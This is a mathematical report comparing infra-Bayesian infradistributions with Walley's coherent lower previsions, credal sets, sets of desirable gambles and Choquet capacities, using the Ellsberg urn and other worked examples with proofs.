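# Infradistributions compared with Walley's coherent lower previsions and credal sets

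## The two theories and an urn that both can describe

Imprecise probability is a family of mathematical theories that represent uncertainty by something weaker than a single probability distribution, usually a set of distributions or a pair of bounds on each expected value. The statistician Peter Walley presented the most developed of these theories in his 1991 book *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities*. Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel have developed since 2020, is a theory of learning and decision for agents whose hypotheses are all, strictly speaking, false. Its basic object is the infradistribution, which takes the place of the probability distribution in ordinary Bayesian theory. Some infradistributions are the same as Walley's sets of distributions, but others are not, or at least not obviously.

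### Prices and credal sets

Both theories start from payoffs rather than events. A gamble is a bounded real-valued function f on a set of possible outcomes, and its holder receives f(ω) if the outcome is ω. Payoffs are measured in units of utility, with the hundredth unit worth as much as the first, so attitudes to risk need no separate treatment. A bet on an event A is the gamble that pays 1 if A happens and 0 if it doesn't (the indicator of A).

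Bruno de Finetti, a founder of the modern Bayesian school, identified a degree of belief with a price. On his account, a person names one fair price for each gamble and is willing to buy below it and sell above it. Wheeler, in *A Gentle Approach to Imprecise Probability*, describes how C.A.B. Smith (in 1961) and Peter Williams (in the 1970s) separately allowed the buying and selling prices to differ. Someone might pay at most 0.30 for a bet and refuse to sell it for less than 0.70, with no obligation to trade at prices in between. Walley adopted this approach and, in *Measures of uncertainty in expert systems* (1996), called the demand for a single price the Bayesian "dogma of precision". To argue against it, he presents an urn of coloured balls, gives no information about them, and asks for the exact probability that the first ball drawn is red.

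The lower prevision of a gamble is the supremum of the prices at which a person will buy it, and the upper prevision is the infimum of the prices at which they will sell it. Selling f for x has the same payoff as buying −f for −x, so the upper prevision of f equals minus the lower prevision of −f, and we need only the lower functional. Let h denote this functional in both theories. The lower probability of an event is h of its indicator, and its upper probability is the upper prevision of that indicator.

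A list of prices makes no sense if the buyer is certain to lose money, which Walley calls a sure loss. Miranda's *A survey of the theory of coherent lower previsions* gives the example of Jack, a game-show contestant who draws a ball from an urn. One prize pays him 10,000 euros if the ball is green, 5,000 if it is red and nothing if it is black. Another pays nothing on green, 5,000 on red and 9,000 on black. If Jack offers 5,000 for the first prize and 5,500 for the second, he pays 10,500 for both and gets back at most 10,000.

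Suppose Jack cuts his second offer to 4,000 and adds that he would sell that prize only for more than 6,000. This removes the sure loss, but his prices are still inconsistent. He has agreed to buy the first prize for 5,000, which leaves him up 5,000 on green, level on red and down 5,000 on black. Selling the second prize for 5,000 gives the same results on green and red, but he loses only 4,000 on black. He should therefore accept that sale too, so his figure of 6,000 is too high. A lower prevision is coherent when no finite combination of the purchases already acceptable under it would justify a higher buying price than the stated one. (Jack's selling price counts, with the sign reversed, as a buying price for the negated prize.)

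When h assigns a value to every gamble, coherence comes down to conditions that one can check by eye. For all gambles f and g and every number c > 0:

- h(f) ≥ inf f, so a person will pay at least the worst payoff;
- h(cf) = c·h(f), so the price scales with the stake;
- h(f + g) ≥ h(f) + h(g), so a bundle is worth at least the sum of its parts.

In these terms, a precise probability differs from an imprecise one only in that its expectation satisfies the last line with equality.

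Walley (1999), in *Towards a Unified Theory of Imprecise Probability*, arrives at the same functionals another way. It defines a coherent lower prevision as the lower envelope of a nonempty set of probability measures, so h(f) is the infimum of the expectations of f under the members of the set. Coherent lower previsions on all gambles correspond one to one with closed convex sets of probabilities, so a person can state either prices or a set and convey the same information. If prices are given for only some gambles, natural extension is the standard least-committal way to fill in the rest. Such a set is usually called a credal set, a term the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) credits to the philosopher Isaac Levi. Levi (1985), in *Imprecision and Indeterminacy in Probability Judgment*, defines a "credal state" as a convex set of normalised, finitely additive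 probability functions.

Levi holds that every probability function in the credal set is permissible for computing expected utility, and that there may be no further fact about which one is right. He rejects the reading on which the agent has one true probability function hidden in a black box and the set lists the candidates. His decision rule admits any option that has the highest expected utility under at least one member of the set, and leaves the choice among those options to further criteria, so he is not committed to judging an option by its worst case.

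The two ways of deciding can conflict, as in an example from Wheeler. An event has a probability somewhere between 0.3 and 0.7, and the choice is between a bet on it, a bet against it, and 0.4 for certain. The worst-case expectation of either bet is 0.3, so a maximiner takes the 0.4. But under any single probability one of the two bets is worth at least 0.5, so the sure 0.4 is never the best option and Levi's rule excludes it. Infra-Bayesianism uses the worst-case rule. So when its h agrees with one of Walley's, the two theories represent an uncertain situation in the same way, but a user of credal sets may still choose differently.

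### The urn

Daniel Ellsberg described an urn in 1961 that holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other sixty are black or yellow in an undisclosed proportion. Someone draws one ball at random. Levi and the encyclopedia both use this example, though the encyclopedia has blue balls instead of black.

The probability of red is 1/3. Let t be the probability of black, which can lie anywhere from 0 to 2/3, so that yellow gets 2/3 − t. Levi recommends just this set: the distribution with no yellow balls, the distribution with no black ones, and every weighted average of the two. Write μ_t for the member with black at t. Its expectation for a gamble f is

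f(R)/3 + t·f(B) + (2/3 − t)·f(Y).

For a fixed gamble this is a straight line in t, so its minimum sits at an end of the interval. At t = 0 the expression equals f(R)/3 + (2/3)·f(Y), and at t = 2/3 it equals f(R)/3 + (2/3)·f(B). The smaller of the two is the lower prevision:

**h(f) = f(R)/3 + (2/3)·min(f(B), f(Y)).**

Replacing min with max gives the upper prevision. A real urn has only 61 possible compositions, one for each number of black balls from 0 to 60. This makes no difference here, because the 61 include both end points and mixing distributions never lowers a minimum of expectations.

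Take a gamble that pays nothing on red, 6 on black and 3 on yellow. The formula gives a buying price of (2/3)·3 = 2 and a selling price of (2/3)·6 = 4. Putting in indicators gives the probabilities, worked here from the same formula:

| Event | Lower probability | Upper probability |
|---|---|---|
| red | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| black | 0 | 2/3 |
| yellow | 0 | 2/3 |
| black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| red or yellow | 1/3 | 1 |
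| red or black | 1/3 | 1 |

Black and yellow each have lower probability 0, while "black or yellow" has 2/3. This difference comes from the min in the formula, because the unknown proportion affects a bet on either colour alone but not a bet on both together. Other pairs of bets can hedge each other in the same way. A bet on black is worth 0 and a bet on "red or yellow" is worth 1/3, but h gives the pair 1 because someone who holds both receives 1 for certain.

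Ellsberg described the urn because many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single distribution can make both choices maximise expected utility. The first requires red to be more probable than black, and the second requires the reverse, because yellow adds the same probability to both bets. In the table, red has a higher worst-case value than black (1/3 against 0), and "black or yellow" has a higher one than "red or yellow" (2/3 against 1/3), so a maximiner makes the same choices. Levi's rule makes both bets in each pair admissible, so it permits the pattern without requiring it.

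### From sets of distributions to infradistributions

Kosoy and Appel came to sets of distributions from learning theory. Their *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, which Appel wrote under the pen name Diffractor, begins with an assumption behind many guarantees for Bayesian learners, that the true environment is one of the learner's hypotheses. They call this the realizable setting and regard it as mostly a toy. If an environment takes more computation to describe than the learner has available, it can't match any hypothesis the learner can compute. This is always the case for an agent whose environment is the whole world, which includes the agent itself.

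They propose learning properties of the environment rather than the environment itself. Suppose a source emits bits, every other bit is 0, and the rest follow no pattern the learner could find. There may be no computable distribution that describes this source correctly, but the set of all distributions under which every other bit is 0 contains the true one. So a hypothesis becomes a closed convex set of distributions. The urn is a small example of the same situation, because we know a definite fact about red but nothing about how the remainder divides.

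An agent with such a hypothesis picks the policy whose worst-case expected utility over the set is highest. Diffractor and Vanessa use the name Murphy for an imagined adversary who chooses that worst case. The adversary gives them a lower bound on expected utility without claiming that the environment is hostile. An agent in an indifferent environment will usually do better than that bound.

Up to this point, infra-Bayesianism uses only a credal set and a maximin rule, and its creators say that it builds on imprecise probability. But they could find no satisfactory way to update a set of environments on an observation while keeping later choices consistent with the earlier plan, so they added two numbers to each distribution.

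The result is an a-measure, a pair (m, b). Here m is a nonnegative measure, which works like a probability distribution except that its total, the mass λ, needn't be 1, so that m = λμ for some probability distribution μ. The constant term b is a number that is at least 0. An a-measure values a gamble f at m(f) + b, where m(f) is the integral of f against m, or equally λ times the expectation of f under μ. An ordinary distribution is the case λ = 1, b = 0. Given a set H of a-measures, the worst-case value is

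h(f) = inf { m(f) + b : (m, b) in H }.

Suppose all sixty uncertain balls in the urn are black, and a fair coin first decides whether the draw happens. If it doesn't, the player receives 1 whatever the gamble. The expected payoff is then half the usual expectation plus 1/2, and the a-measure is (½μ, ½), where μ gives 1/3 to red and 2/3 to black. A bet on red has an expected payoff of 1/6 + 1/2 = 2/3, and a bet on yellow has 0 + 1/2 = 1/2. A mass below 1 can naturally be read as leaving some chance that the gamble is never played. A mass above 1 is harder to interpret, though the definitions allow it.

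Adding a positive amount to the constant term of a member of H gives an a-measure with a higher value for every gamble, so including it in H can't change any infimum. Upper completion adds all such points, so that sets with the same h become the same set. The minimal points are the members that upper completion could not have added, and they alone determine h.

### The two published definitions

Kosoy and Appel published two definitions of an infradistribution, one in August 2020 and a broader one that December. Each definition has two forms, a set and a functional, with a proof that each form determines the other.

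| | August 2020 | December 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes | a compact metric space | a Polish space |
| Payoffs | continuous functions into [0, 1] | all bounded continuous real functions |
| The set H | nonempty, closed, convex, upper-complete and normalised; every minimal point is an a-measure | closed, convex, upper-complete and normalised, with all members a-measures whose measure parts lie in a compact set |
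| The functional h | monotone, concave, uniformly continuous, h(0) = 0, h(1) = 1 | monotone, concave, Lipschitz, h(0) = 0, h(1) = 1, with compact almost-support |

A Polish space admits a complete metric and has a countable dense subset. The natural numbers and the real line are both Polish, and neither is compact. Monotone means that raising payoffs never lowers h, and concave means that h of a mixture of two gambles is at least the same mixture of their values. Lipschitz means that the difference between the values of two gambles is at most a fixed multiple of the largest difference between their payoffs. Compact almost-support means that, for any ε > 0, there is a compact set of outcomes such that changing a gamble only outside it moves h by at most ε times the largest change in payoff. In the August version, H also has members with partly negative measures, because that version uses a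 larger upper completion.

Normalisation means the same thing in both. On the set side, h(0) = 0 means that the smallest constant term b in H is 0, and h(1) = 1 means that the smallest value of λ + b is 1. With payoffs in [0, 1], these conditions fix the values of the worst and best possible gambles. Once payoffs can be any bounded function, 1 has no special status, as Kosoy and Appel admitted when they kept the convention. They allowed the wider class of payoffs anyway because several ways of combining infradistributions work far better on it, and because it allows infinite spaces that the August definition excludes.

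The definitions differ even when there is only one possible outcome, so that a gamble is just a number x. The functional (1 − e^(−x)) / (1 − e^(−1)) rises with x, is concave, and sends 0 to 0 and 1 to 1. On the interval [0, 1] it satisfies the August definition. Over the whole real line it fails the December definition, which requires a Lipschitz functional, because its slope grows without limit as x falls. This example and the urn calculations that follow are this report's own. From here on, "infradistribution" means the December version unless the text names the other.

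Most of the technical conditions don't matter for the urn, because with three outcomes every gamble is continuous and the whole space is compact. Walley's gambles and the December payoffs are therefore the same functions. Let H consist of all pairs (μ_t, b) with t between 0 and 2/3 and b ≥ 0. H is closed and convex, and raising the constant term of any member gives another member. Its measure parts form a line segment, which is compact. Every (μ_t, 0) has constant term 0 and λ + b = 1, and no member has a smaller sum. So H is an infradistribution. The infimum of m(f) + b over H is reached at b = 0, where it equals the earlier minimum over the credal set, f(R)/3 + (2/3)·min(f(B), f(Y)). Kosoy and Appel call an infradistribution crisp when, as here, all its minimal points have mass 1 and constant term 0.

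Now bring back the coin. If the sixty balls are all yellow, the draw goes ahead as usual. If they are all black, the coin toss comes first, with its payment of 1 when there is no draw. The player doesn't know which of these holds. Taking the worse of the two a-measures gives a new functional:

k(f) = min( f(R)/3 + (2/3)·f(Y), f(R)/6 + f(B)/3 + 1/2 ).

The functional k sends 0 to 0 and 1 to 1, and the upper completion of the mixtures of these two a-measures is an infradistribution. A bet of 1 on yellow is worth min(2/3, 1/2) = 1/2. A bet of 2 on yellow is worth min(4/3, 1/2), which is still 1/2, because the worst-case value comes entirely from the constant term, which doesn't grow with the stake. A coherent lower prevision must double when the stake doubles, so no credal set over red, black and yellow reproduces k.

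Kosoy and Appel wrote in August 2020 that they had arrived at sets of distributions independently and found the imprecise-probability literature only afterward. In December they identified crisp infradistributions with the lower previsions of Walley's book. They claimed as new the extra data on each distribution, which they wanted for consistent updating, and the connection to reinforcement learning. Two questions remain. When both theories start from the same credal set, as they can with the urn, which constructions built on it (joint models, combined beliefs, conditional values) give exactly the same numbers? And what do the constant term, the variable mass and the upper completion make possible that a credal set does not, and did earlier work really lack them?

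## Why crisp infradistributions are coherent lower previsions

The urn gave the same functional h whether we described it by a credal set or by an infradistribution, and that agreement does not depend on the urn. With finitely many outcomes, every coherent lower prevision on all gambles is the functional of exactly one crisp infradistribution, and the functional of every crisp infradistribution is a coherent lower prevision. With infinitely many outcomes, this correspondence holds only under extra conditions, because the two theories allow different gambles and different kinds of probability.

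Kosoy and Appel identify crisp infradistributions with Walley's lower previsions in a single sentence, where they also name Shige Peng's nonlinear expectations as an earlier counterpart. They call crispness the most important and best-behaved special property of an infradistribution. The proofs and numerical examples below were worked out for this report unless a source is given.

### Two lists of axioms

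Let h be a functional on a linear space of gambles that contains the constants. The set of all gambles is such a space, and so is the set of bounded continuous gambles. Miranda explains that a functional on such a space is coherent exactly when it satisfies Walley's three conditions.

| Walley | Crisp infradistribution |
|---|---|
| h(f) ≥ inf f | h is monotone |
| h(af) = a·h(f) for a ≥ 0 | h(c + af) = c + a·h(f) for a ≥ 0 and any real c |
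| h(f + g) ≥ h(f) + h(g) | h is concave |

Every infradistribution is monotone and concave, so only the equation in the middle row is specific to crisp infradistributions. Setting a = 0 in that equation gives h(c) = c, which includes the normalisation conditions h(0) = 0 and h(1) = 1.

Suppose h satisfies the left-hand column. The right-hand column follows in four steps.

- **Constants.** The bound by the infimum gives h(c) ≥ c and h(−c) ≥ −c. Since 0 = h(c − c) ≥ h(c) + h(−c), we also have h(c) ≤ −h(−c) ≤ c. So h(c) = c.
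- **Adding a constant.** By superadditivity (the bottom left condition), h(f + c) ≥ h(f) + c. The same inequality, applied to f + c and −c, gives h(f) ≥ h(f + c) − c. So h(f + c) = h(f) + c, and replacing f by af gives the middle equation.
- **Monotonicity.** If f ≥ g, then h(f) ≥ h(g) + h(f − g) ≥ h(g) + inf(f − g) ≥ h(g).
- **Concavity.** For p between 0 and 1, h(pf + (1−p)g) ≥ h(pf) + h((1−p)g) = p·h(f) + (1−p)·h(g).

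The way back is shorter. A gamble f is never below the constant inf f, so monotonicity gives h(f) ≥ h(inf f) = inf f. Scaling is the middle equation with c = 0. For superadditivity, write f + g as twice the even mixture of f and g:

h(f + g) = 2·h(½f + ½g) ≥ 2·(½h(f) + ½h(g)) = h(f) + h(g).

The December definition also requires h to be Lipschitz, but this needs no separate assumption. If f and g never differ by more than d, then f ≤ g + d, so h(f) ≤ h(g) + d, and the same holds with f and g exchanged. *Finitely additive extensions of distribution functions and moment sequences* (Miranda, de Cooman and Quaeghebeur) lists monotonicity and uniform continuity among the consequences of coherence.

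On the urn, the gamble f that pays 0 on red, 6 on black and 3 on yellow has h(f) = 2. Doubling f and adding 5 changes the payoffs to 5, 17 and 11. The urn formula then gives 5/3 + (2/3)·11 = 9, which equals 5 + 2·2, as the middle equation requires. The functional k from the coin toss does not satisfy that equation, because doubling a bet on yellow left its value at 1/2.

### From h to a set, in two ways

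Walley's lower envelope theorem expresses prices in terms of probabilities. A linear prevision is a coherent lower prevision that is additive, so its buying and selling prices coincide. Let M(h) be the set of linear previsions P with P(f) ≥ h(f) for every gamble f in the domain of h. By the theorem, h is coherent exactly when h(f) is the minimum of P(f) over all P in M(h), for every such f. Bickis, in *The Geometry of Imprecise Inference*, locates the theorem in section 3.3.3 of Walley's book.

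In the urn example, we can recover the credal set from the prices. Any P in M(h) must give red at least 1/3 and "black or yellow" at least 2/3. These bounds add up to 1, so both hold with equality. The other prices don't restrict how P divides the remaining 2/3 between black and yellow, so M(h) is the original set of distributions μ_t.

In general, the proof uses the Hahn–Banach theorem, which extends a linear functional from a smaller space to a larger one without breaking an upper bound. Fix a gamble f₀ and let u(f) = −h(−f) be the upper prevision. On the multiples of f₀, define L(a·f₀) = a·h(f₀). Then L ≤ u on these multiples, because L(a·f₀) = h(a·f₀) ≤ u(a·f₀) when a ≥ 0, and L(a·f₀) = u(a·f₀) when a < 0. Hahn–Banach extends L to all gambles while keeping L ≤ u. Applying this bound to −f gives L(f) ≥ h(f), so L belongs to M(h), and it agrees with h at f₀. The minimum therefore exists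 and equals h(f₀).

The correspondence is one to one if we count only convex sets that are closed in the weak* topology, in which previsions converge when their values on each gamble converge. We can enlarge a set without changing its lower envelope only by adding mixtures or limits of its existing members. Miranda and colleagues add that these closed convex sets are automatically compact.

Kosoy and Appel reach their sets by Legendre–Fenchel duality, a standard tool of convex analysis that describes a concave function by the straight lines (in higher dimensions, the planes) lying above its graph. An a-measure (m, b) is such a plane, because it assigns to f the value m(f) + b, which is linear in f apart from the constant. They recover H from h by the formula

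H = { (m, b) : b ≥ sup over f of [h(f) − m(f)] },

written here without the sign changes in their notation. The condition on b is the same as m(f) + b ≥ h(f) for all f. So H contains every a-measure that dominates h, just as M(h) contains every linear prevision that does.

Let h be crisp. If h(f) − m(f) is positive for some gamble f, scaling f up makes the difference as large as we like, so the supremum is infinite and no finite b is large enough. Otherwise, m dominates h and the supremum is 0. Taking f to be the constant gambles 1 and −1 then shows that m has mass exactly 1. H therefore consists of the probability distributions in M(h), each paired with every b ≥ 0, and its minimal points have λ = 1 and b = 0.

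In the urn example, half of one of the distributions, ½μ_t, cannot enter H, however large the constant b. A sure payoff of 100 has h = 100, but its value under ½μ_t is 50, so b would have to be at least 50. A sure payoff of 1,000 would require b to be at least 500, and the requirement grows without limit as the payoff increases. Legendre–Fenchel duality covers every infradistribution, and for crisp ones it gives Walley's credal set with a redundant constant attached. A further problem with infinitely many outcomes is that a linear prevision need not come from an ordinary probability measure.

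### Prices for only a few gambles

An infradistribution assigns a value to every bounded continuous gamble. Walley's definitions also work for someone who has considered only two gambles. Bickis regards this freedom to give an incomplete description as the novelty in Walley's account of previsions.

Avoiding sure loss is the minimum that Walley demands of such a list. For every finite selection f₁, …, fₙ from the gambles with prices, repeats allowed,

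sup over ω of Σ [fᵢ(ω) − h(fᵢ)] ≥ 0.

If this condition fails, the purchases together lose at least some fixed amount in every outcome. Jack, the game-show contestant, violated it with his first pair of offers, for which the sum in the formula is at most −500.

Natural extension works out what the stated prices imply for a new gamble. A price p for f is already justified if f − p pays at least as much, in every outcome, as some combination of purchases the person accepts. The natural extension is the supremum of such prices:

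E(f) = sup over λᵢ ≥ 0 of inf over ω of { f(ω) − Σ λᵢ [gᵢ(ω) − h(gᵢ)] },

where the gᵢ range over finite selections of gambles with prices. Miranda continues Jack's story with a third prize, which pays 2,000 on green, 3,000 on red and 4,000 on black. Jack's coherent prices are now 5,000 for the first prize and 4,000 for the second, which pays nothing on green, 5,000 on red and 9,000 on black. The supremum comes from a fifth of the second prize. Buying that fifth for 800 changes his wealth by −800, 200 and 1,000 on the three colours, while buying the third prize for 2,800 changes it by −800, 200 and 1,200. He should therefore pay up to 2,800.

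The set of compatible probabilities gives the same answer. Among the urns consistent with Jack's two prices, the lowest expected value of the third prize is 0.2·2,000 + 0.8·3,000 = 2,800, reached with 20% green balls, 80% red and no black.

Natural extension also corrects some inconsistent lists of prices. For example, it lowers Jack's selling price for the second prize from 6,000 to 5,000. But if a list incurs a sure loss, the formula returns infinity for every gamble, because multiplying the losing combination by a large enough λ justifies any price.

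With finitely many outcomes, the natural extension of a list that avoids sure loss is always the functional of a crisp infradistribution. Natural extension therefore gives a way to construct h but doesn't produce a new kind of h. The situation is different with infinitely many outcomes, because the bounded continuous gambles may then be only some of the gambles that Walley admits.

### Infinitely many outcomes

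A probability is countably additive if the probabilities of any infinite sequence of disjoint events add up to the probability of their union. A finitely additive probability need only satisfy this for finite collections of disjoint events. Walley's linear previsions on all gambles are expectations under finitely additive probabilities. Kosoy and Appel use countably additive measures, as is standard in measure theory.

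This difference disappears on a compact space as long as gambles are continuous. *Measures and all that* (2014) gives the relevant form of the Riesz representation theorem, which pairs the positive linear functionals on the continuous functions of a compact metric space one to one with the finite Borel measures. These measures are countably additive, so every coherent lower prevision on the continuous gambles over [0, 1] is the functional of a crisp infradistribution. The compact almost-support condition holds trivially because the whole space is compact.

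The two theories begin to disagree on discontinuous gambles. Suppose we know a point mass at x in [0, 1] only through continuous gambles, so that h(f) = f(x), and consider a bet on the event {x}. *The moment problem for finitely additive probabilities* (Miranda, de Cooman and Quaeghebeur, 2008) gives a simple form of the natural extension for this situation, in which the lower value of the bet is the supremum of h(f) over the continuous gambles f that lie below it. Any such f is at most 0 at every point other than x, and by continuity also at x, so the lower value is 0. A continuous gamble that lies above the bet must be at least 1 at x, and the constant 1 achieves this, so the upper value is 1.

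The countably additive measure in the Riesz theorem gives probability 1 to every open interval around x. Since these intervals shrink to x, countable additivity implies that {x} also has probability 1. With only finite additivity, all the mass can instead lie arbitrarily close to x on one side, so that every open interval containing x has probability 1 but {x} has probability 0. Miranda and colleagues use de Finetti's phrase "adherent mass" for this case. Every continuous gamble has the same expectation under it as under an ordinary point mass at x.

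The problem also affects larger sets than single points. Miranda and colleagues show that exact values for all continuous gambles on [0, 1], whatever those values are, leave the rational numbers with lower probability 0 and upper probability 1. This holds for the uniform distribution, for example, even though its countably additive version gives the rationals probability 0, because there are countably many of them and each has probability 0.

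A crisp infradistribution on [0, 1] can be extended to a lower prevision on a wider class of gambles in more than one way. Natural extension gives the lowest coherent values. Taking the infimum of the integrals against the countably additive members of the credal set gives another coherent extension, whose values are sometimes much higher. Kosoy and Appel's definition assigns no value to the indicator of a single point {x}, because that indicator isn't continuous.

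They considered admitting measurable gambles, which would have let an agent update on any measurable event. They decided against it because the sets would then need finitely additive measures, which they expected to cause subtle problems throughout the proofs. Finitely additive probabilities are awkward to handle individually. According to Miranda and colleagues, those that extend a given assignment on an infinite set usually can't be constructed and are known to exist only through results such as Hahn–Banach. But the same paper credits Walley with showing that one can compute with their lower envelope directly. Working with h therefore avoids much of the difficulty, though this helps less with proofs that depend on the sets.

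Compact almost-support is a real restriction when the outcome space isn't compact. Let the outcomes be the natural numbers and let h(f) = inf f. Miranda and colleagues call this the vacuous prevision, and it represents complete ignorance. It is coherent, because inf(f + g) ≥ inf f + inf g and the other two conditions are immediate. But h doesn't have compact almost-support, and this isn't due to the choice of gambles, since every gamble on the natural numbers is continuous.

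The compact subsets of the natural numbers are the finite ones. Given any finite set C, let f be 1 everywhere, and let g be 1 on C and 0 elsewhere. The two gambles agree on C and never differ by more than 1, so if C met the compact almost-support condition for ε = 1/2, h(f) and h(g) could differ by at most 1/2. But h(f) = 1 and h(g) = 0. No finite set therefore meets the condition, and h isn't an infradistribution. For each n, however, the functional that takes the minimum of f over the numbers from 1 to n is an infradistribution, and these functionals converge to inf f as n grows. Limits of this kind preserve coherence, as Miranda notes, but they can lose compact almost-support.

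Walley's theorem still gives h as a minimum, but it needs probabilities that are only finitely additive. For the gamble f(n) = 1/n on the positive integers, the infimum is 0. Every countably additive distribution gives some number positive probability, so its expectation of f is positive. A finitely additive probability that assigns 0 to every finite set has expectation exactly 0. *Elements of affine model theory* (2024) states a form of the Riesz theorem that gives only a finitely additive measure, called a charge, for bounded continuous functions on a broad class of spaces, and a countably additive measure when the space is compact.

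Compact almost-support restores countable additivity. Suppose a coherent h has this property, and let P be in M(h). Take a gamble f that is 0 on the compact set for ε and lies between −1 and 1 elsewhere. Since f agrees with the zero gamble on that set, h(f) and h(−f) are both at least −ε. P dominates h, so P(f) lies between −ε and ε. The same compact set gives this bound for every P in M(h). By standard theorems of measure theory, each P then comes from a countably additive measure, and these measures form a compact set. Those theorems also give the converse.

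| Outcomes | Example | Coherent lower previsions on the bounded continuous gambles that are crisp infradistributions |
|---|---|---|
| finite set | the urn | all of them |
| compact metric space | [0, 1] | all of them |
| other Polish space | the natural numbers | those with compact almost-support |

Kosoy and Appel say that the condition rules out too much Knightian uncertainty, meaning uncertainty to which one can't attach probabilities. Adding a point at infinity to the natural numbers partly avoids this problem by making the space compact. Complete ignorance is then a crisp infradistribution, but only gambles whose payoffs converge as the number grows remain continuous, which excludes a bet that the number is even.

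Little is lost in the learning problems that motivated the theory. If an agent has finitely many possible actions and observations at each step, its infinite histories form a compact metric space, and the event that a history begins in a particular way has a continuous indicator. Complete ignorance about an endless sequence of bits is therefore a crisp infradistribution, and h assigns a value to every event the agent can observe in finite time.

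### Preferences that h cannot record

Walley's theory can also describe belief in more detail than h does, by listing the gambles a person would accept instead of reducing them to prices. *Imprecise probabilities and some aspects of their connection with GTP* (de Cooman, 2010) gives four rules for a coherent set R of really desirable gambles. R contains no gamble that can lose but can't gain, and it contains every gamble that can gain but can't lose. It also contains the sum of any two of its members and every positive multiple of a member. The lower prevision of f is then the supremum of the prices α for which f − α is in R.

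This supremum loses information about gambles on the boundary, where the price equals the supremum. Suppose there are three outcomes, a, b and c, and fix q strictly between 0 and 1. Put f in R if f(a) > 0, or if f(a) = 0 and q·f(b) + (1−q)·f(c) > 0. This R satisfies all four rules. The lower prevision is h(f) = f(a) for every such q, so h amounts to certainty that a will happen.

A price α for f contingent on "b or c" is one at which the person accepts f − α, with the deal called off if a happens. De Cooman defines the conditional lower prevision as the supremum of these prices, which here equals q·f(b) + (1−q)·f(c). A bet on b is then worth 1/2 if q = 1/2 and 1/4 if q = 1/4. The two people have the same h but different dispositions, so the difference can't be calculated from h.

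In *Coherent Predictive Inference under Exchangeability with Imprecise Probabilities*, de Cooman, De Bock and Diniz prefer sets of desirable gambles as the basic model, partly because of how they handle conditioning on events of lower probability zero. They also rank three models by increasing expressive power: lower probabilities of events, lower previsions, and sets of desirable gambles. A crisp infradistribution is as expressive as a lower prevision, because it contains exactly the information in h.

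Non-crisp infradistributions don't supply the detail that sets of desirable gambles add at the boundary. Any positive multiple of a desirable gamble must also be desirable, which forces h to scale with the stake, so a functional such as k can't come from any coherent set R. General infradistributions drop this rule.

### A buying price or a guaranteed value

Even where h is the same function in both theories, its interpretation differs. For Walley, h(f) is a buying price, and a person may be undecided at prices between it and the selling price. Kosoy and Appel treat h(f) as a worst-case value that an agent uses to compare whole policies. Because these values are numbers, the agent always either prefers one of two policies or is indifferent between them.

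Miranda also describes the interpretation that Levi rejects, in which the set contains candidates for one correct prevision. This is similar to an infra-Bayesian hypothesis, which is a property of the true environment, but the interpretation doesn't require choosing by the worst case.

Someone who makes a single purchase and holds nothing else will behave the same way whether h(f) is read as a price or as a guarantee. Buying f at price p leaves the gamble f − p, and h(f − p) = h(f) − p by the middle equation of the crisp list. A maximiner therefore gains by buying f if and only if p is below h(f).

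A person with a coherent set of desirable gambles and a maximiner disagree about a free ticket that pays 1 if the ball from the urn is black. The ticket can gain and can't lose, so every coherent set of desirable gambles contains it, and a person with such a set strictly prefers it to nothing. The maximiner is indifferent because the ticket's worst-case value is 0, the same as that of nothing.

The price a maximiner will pay for a ticket also depends on what they already own. Suppose someone holds the ticket on black and can buy a ticket on "red or yellow" for 0.9. The two tickets together are certain to pay 1, so the purchase raises the worst-case value from 0 to 0.1, and the maximiner buys. But the probability of "red or yellow" may be anywhere from 1/3 to 1, and the purchase raises expected utility if that probability is above 0.9 and lowers it if it is below. In the terms of de Cooman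 and colleagues, neither buying nor declining is robustly preferred, and a person with these beliefs is undecided.

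## What capacities can and cannot express

The probabilities of events determine the expectation of every gamble under a single probability distribution, but lower probabilities of events usually don't determine a lower prevision. Miranda points out that infinitely many coherent lower previsions can share the same lower probabilities, and gives this as the reason Walley's theory starts from gambles. An older line of work starts from events instead. It gives each event a number, without requiring these numbers to be additive, and computes the value of a gamble from them. Only some crisp infradistributions arise this way, and no non-crisp ones do. The proofs and numerical examples below are this report's own unless a source is named.

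### The Choquet integral

A capacity v gives every event a number between 0 and 1. The impossible event gets 0, the set Ω of all outcomes gets 1, and enlarging an event never lowers its number. Gustave Choquet, a French mathematician, studied these set functions in 1953 and gave his name to the integral that goes with them. For a bounded gamble f, Chau, Caprio and Muandet (2025), in *Integral Imprecise Probability Metrics*, write it as

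C(f) = inf f + ∫ v(f ≥ t) dt, with t running from inf f to sup f,

where f ≥ t is the event that f pays at least t. We can think of f as a guaranteed payment of inf f plus a stack of thin bets, one at each level t, where each bet pays only if f reaches its level. The integral prices every bet with v and adds up the prices. If v is a probability, the result is the ordinary expectation.

Let v be the lower probability from the urn, and let f be the gamble that pays 0 on red, 6 on black and 3 on yellow. Its guaranteed payment is 0. It pays at least 3 on "black or yellow", where v = 2/3, so the levels between 0 and 3 contribute 3·(2/3) = 2. It pays more than 3 only on black, where v = 0, so the levels between 3 and 6 contribute nothing. The integral is therefore 2, the same as the buying price h(f).

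If red pays 9 instead, the guaranteed payment is 3. The levels from 3 to 6 add 3·v(red or black) = 1, and the levels from 6 to 9 add 3·v(red) = 1. The total is 3 + 1 + 1 = 5, and the urn formula also gives 9/3 + (2/3)·3 = 5. The two calculations agree for every ordering of the three payoffs, so the lower probabilities of events determine h for the urn.

### When the integral is concave

The integral doesn't always behave so well. Suppose two coins are each fair, but we know nothing about how their outcomes are related. Let A be heads on the first coin and D heads on the second. Both events have lower probability 1/2. The event "A or D" also has lower probability 1/2, because the coins might always agree, and "A and D" has lower probability 0, because they might always differ.

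A person who holds a bet on each coin has an expected payoff of exactly 1, whatever the dependence between the coins. But the Choquet integral of the combined payoff is v(A or D) + v(A and D) = 1/2. This is less than the sum of the two bets' separate integrals, which are 1/2 each. An infradistribution can't give these values, since it must be concave.

A capacity is 2-monotone if, for all events A and D,

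v(A ∪ D) + v(A ∩ D) ≥ v(A) + v(D).

The coins violate this inequality, with 1/2 on the left and 1 on the right. On a finite set, the Choquet integral is concave exactly when the capacity is 2-monotone.

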